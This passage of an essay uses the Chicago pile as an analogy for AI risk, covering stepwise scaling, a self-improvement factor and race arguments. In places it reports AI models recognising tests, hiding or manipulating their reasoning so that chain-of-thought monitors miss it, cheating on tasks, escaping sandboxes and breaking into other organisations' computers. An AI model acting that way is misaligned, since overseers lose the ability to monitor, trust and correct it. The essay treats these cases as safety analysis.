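Yudkowsky and Soares write that a reactor explodes if it goes 0.65 per cent further past the critical point. This is only partly right for the Chicago pile. Its power would have grown too fast for a person to respond, but it could not have caused a nuclear explosion because the graphite slowed the neutrons far too much.

They also say the power doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a 16,000-fold rise. To end at half a watt, the pile would have had to start at about 30 millionths of a watt, a hundredth of what it had produced while still unfinished at layer 54. The real rise was probably a few hundredfold at most.

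They make a more important mistake when they credit the builders' understanding for the way the pile would have slowed down as it heated up. Most of that effect came from uranium-238, which captures more neutrons when it is hot, so a team that had never heard of the effect would have benefited from it too.

In the "Chicago Exclusion Zone" scenario, an unknown effect raises the multiplication factor from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can react. Based on the rough figure for later graphite reactors, an excess of 0.02 would disappear once the uranium had warmed by about 1,000 °C, which matches the upper estimate of a runaway given earlier. The pile would then have held about 0.7 terabecquerels of caesium-137. After Chernobyl, Ukrainian law required resettlement above 555,000 becquerels per square metre. If all the pile's caesium had escaped and settled evenly at that level, it would have covered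 about 1.3 square kilometres, roughly the campus and a few blocks around it.

Even if every atom of uranium-235 in the pile had split, it would have produced less than half as much caesium as Chernobyl released. A real fire would have released only part of that caesium, so a lasting exclusion zone of any size was unlikely. People in and beside the stadium could still have died. These corrections make Fermi's test easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, but they make it a worse guide to AI, because nobody has found a comparable physical limit on the harm AI could do.

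Some people err in the other direction. In November 2025, The Washington Times published a reader's letter about runaway AI that presents the pile as a gamble that went ahead even though some feared a massive explosion. The writer may have confused the pile with the atomic bomb, which did prompt fears that it would ignite the atmosphere.

### Was understanding enough?

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the history of the pile counts against the strong form of that premise. Fermi's team had underestimated k and planned too large a pile, so they needed neutron counts and cadmium strips as well as theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a control rod but not the automatic safety rods or the three detectors that could trigger them. This equipment gave real protection, though it was not a form of deep understanding.

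A weaker version of the premise survives, because theory told Fermi what to count and how the count should change as the pile grew.

People sometimes control things they don't understand. Doctors used anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI cites fusion machines, which hold a plasma that would otherwise break up within milliseconds. Their control systems are fast but fairly simple, so quick correction can make up for poor prediction.

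Neither example carries over easily to the most dangerous AI systems. A mistake with an anaesthetic kills one patient, and doctors learn from it. Some AI models have behaved differently when they recognised a test, which a plasma cannot do. Understanding matters most when the first mistake would do unacceptable harm or when the results of a trial can't be trusted.

AI developers could weaken the argument by writing down, before each training run, which dangerous abilities and habits they expect the new model to have, and then being right several times in a row. None appears to have published such a record.

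### Can developers approach the danger in steps?

Fermi started with small test piles, then built up a larger one gradually, and finally drew out the last strip a little at a time. On the second reading, a team can make a new system safe by building up to it in small steps like these, provided it measures at every step.

Leading AI developers now reason similarly. Pachocki wants researchers to build safety cases for increasingly capable models, and to scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would also work in steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, and on whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

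Amodei's point is true of the pile. The same graphite and uranium would have been much more dangerous with a crew that took no readings. But the example shows only that care reduces the risk, not that the care now available reduces it enough.

Developers have shown that they will sometimes stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety work. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). There were also warning signs for weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that danger from AI sometimes gives warning.

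The case for steps is weakest on measurement. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Like Anthropic, the company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that models do not learn to hide it. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down.

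Fermi's forecasts improved as the pile approached the critical point. If his counter had become less sensitive as the pile grew, his graph would have put the critical layer too high, and the crew would have kept building for too long. Developers who rely on a monitor that loses sensitivity could make the same kind of mistake.

Pachocki hopes to fix the method by also monitoring the model's internal activity. If the monitoring works and catches problems that nobody designed it to find, the case for proceeding in steps will be much stronger. A dangerous ability that appeared between two checkpoints with no earlier sign would badly weaken that case.

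### What would an AI counter have to count?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a number that could do for AI research what the multiplication factor does for a pile:

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, approval and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Gains build on one another from one generation of models to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

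Suppose a 1 per cent gain in ability could raise productivity by 2 per cent but makes further progress 1 per cent harder, and 40 per cent of the productivity gain reaches the next model. R is then 0.4 × 2/1, or 0.8. If the company improves its checking so that 60 per cent reaches the next model, R rises to 1.2. Testing the model alone would miss this change, because the model is no more capable than before.

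The speed of progress would not show whether R has passed 1 either. In Burtsev's basic model, more computing power can speed up research without changing R, and a loop whose R has just passed 1 looks like ordinary acceleration.

Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. The combined figure is 1.1, so together they are past the threshold, but a company that measured only its own loop could honestly report that it was below it. Similarly, two piles that are each too small to become critical can become critical together if they stand close to each other.

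In this model, an improvement can speed up research again only once it is built into a new AI system, and this delay limits growth somewhat as delayed neutrons did in the pile. With a six-month delay, an extra gain could double no faster than about every 23 months if R were 1.2, or every six months if R were 2. That would give people time to respond, unless AI also shortened the development cycle.

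R is a candidate for the number for developers to watch, but nobody has measured the three quantities in its formula well enough to calculate it. Burtsev presents his scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would be useful, but they would not measure R, because AI could do nearly all the research while R stayed below 1.

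### Larger piles without an absorber

A thought experiment from online debates about AI safety gives another reason to doubt the case for steps. In it, Fermi has the idea of a neutron-absorbing rod, but nobody knows of a material that absorbs neutrons. While he tests materials, a company called DeepPile purifies uranium and builds larger and larger piles, on the theory that control rods will be easier to test on a pile near the critical point. The larger piles don't help Fermi, who already has a problem to work on and mainly needs time.

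The real Fermi was better off, because physicists had known since the mid-1930s that cadmium absorbs slow neutrons. AI developers can switch a model off, but they lack a reliable way to make it behave well in situations its training did not cover. Pachocki describes two methods in use. Rewarding good behaviour during training often works, but can fail in such situations. Training a model on examples of good conduct gives it sound habits, but later training on very hard goals can distort its reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

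People who favour building reply that almost all the work is in turning an idea into a working device, and that serious flaws in most technologies have appeared only at full scale. Pachocki offers some support for this, noting that training models from human feedback and monitoring their written reasoning both grew out of general progress in AI, and that such monitoring was impossible before reasoning models existed.

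The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can study today's problems in existing models. In many cases they probably can, since these models already escape sandboxes, cheat on tasks and recognise when they are being tested. The thought experiment would be much less convincing if the next important safety methods worked only on much stronger models.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

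Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject the comparison in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They accept that bombs and large AI models both need scarce physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. A power reactor can run without the steps needed to make bomb material, whereas the same AI system can help design a medicine or a poison. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Private companies also do most AI development. They built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

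These are strong objections to imitating the treaties that limit nuclear weapons, but weaker objections to comparing the approval of two first experiments. A reactor test and a training run can raise the same questions about evidence even if one product is much easier to copy. Ease of copying does affect the size of the harm, because a model could be stolen in a way the Chicago pile could not. Private ownership makes it harder to settle who has authority, because no AI company has someone above it like General Groves, who answered to the government for the whole effort.

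Klyman and Piliero also draw a useful idea from a US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries could give similar notice before large training runs, though the notice would help only if somebody could act on it before the run began.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who opposed licensing, make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also think the main dangers come from how people use AI. If so, a first training run is unlike a first chain reaction, because little happens until people use the model.

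The incidents of 2026 count against part of this, since models broke into other organisations' computers during testing, before any customer had used the models. But the damage was limited, and developers responded with fairly ordinary engineering, such as cutting network connections and improving alarms. AI research is a larger test, because an AI company can adopt its own tools immediately, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they work. If AI is already causing much of the recent acceleration, as METR believes, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

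### Does a race justify the risk?

Compton's staff hurried because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and people use a similar argument about AI and China. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but also says that building it too fast is reckless and wants developers to slow down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to any slowdown.

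Others think the race is the main danger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an explosion in AI capability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow the race. His colleague Alex Zhao saw a parallel with the Manhattan Project and worried that governments afraid of losing might accept the risk of a catastrophe.

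A rival's existence justifies hurrying only if hurrying would change who finishes first and losing would be bad enough to outweigh the extra risk of an accident. Suppose waiting would raise the chance of a rival finishing first by 10 percentage points.

| How bad an accident would be, compared with losing the race | Extra risk of an accident worth accepting |
|---|---|
| One-hundredth as bad | Any |
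| Equally bad | Less than 10 percentage points |
| Ten times as bad | Less than 1 percentage point |

The first row fairly describes what Compton's staff believed in 1942. Losing control of a very powerful AI could harm everyone, including the country that built it, so the lower rows seem to fit AI better. Somebody who thinks AI accidents will stay small could reasonably disagree.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives one reason a lead could matter a great deal. Even a tenfold speed-up from fully automated research would fit a decade of AI development into a year, so a lead of a few months might become very large. It also warns that the safeguards on current systems have only limited reliability, so the leader might also be the first to lose control.

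In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Answering these questions would strengthen the case for hurrying more than another warning about losing would.

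People in today's AI race can find out much more about their rivals than Compton could about the German programme. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company able to build models at or near the frontier, and said the Chinese company's progress would depend on its supply of chips.

The present race is also public, so each side's efforts can speed up the other's. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. A public American push to win at AI may drive China to work faster. The Chicago pile could hardly have had that effect on the Germans, because it was secret.

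Compton also could not have negotiated a slower pace with Germany, but AI developers can talk to their rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. If China also agreed to slow down and inspectors could confirm it, most of the case for hurrying would disappear, though evidence that a rival was secretly going ahead would restore it.

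Karpf's main objection is about who should decide. He agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed how to pace it. Compton was in a similar position, since he had a deadline to meet and his own forecast to defend. Amodei may be right about the danger, as Compton was about the doubling time, but that would not entitle him to decide how much risk other people should bear.
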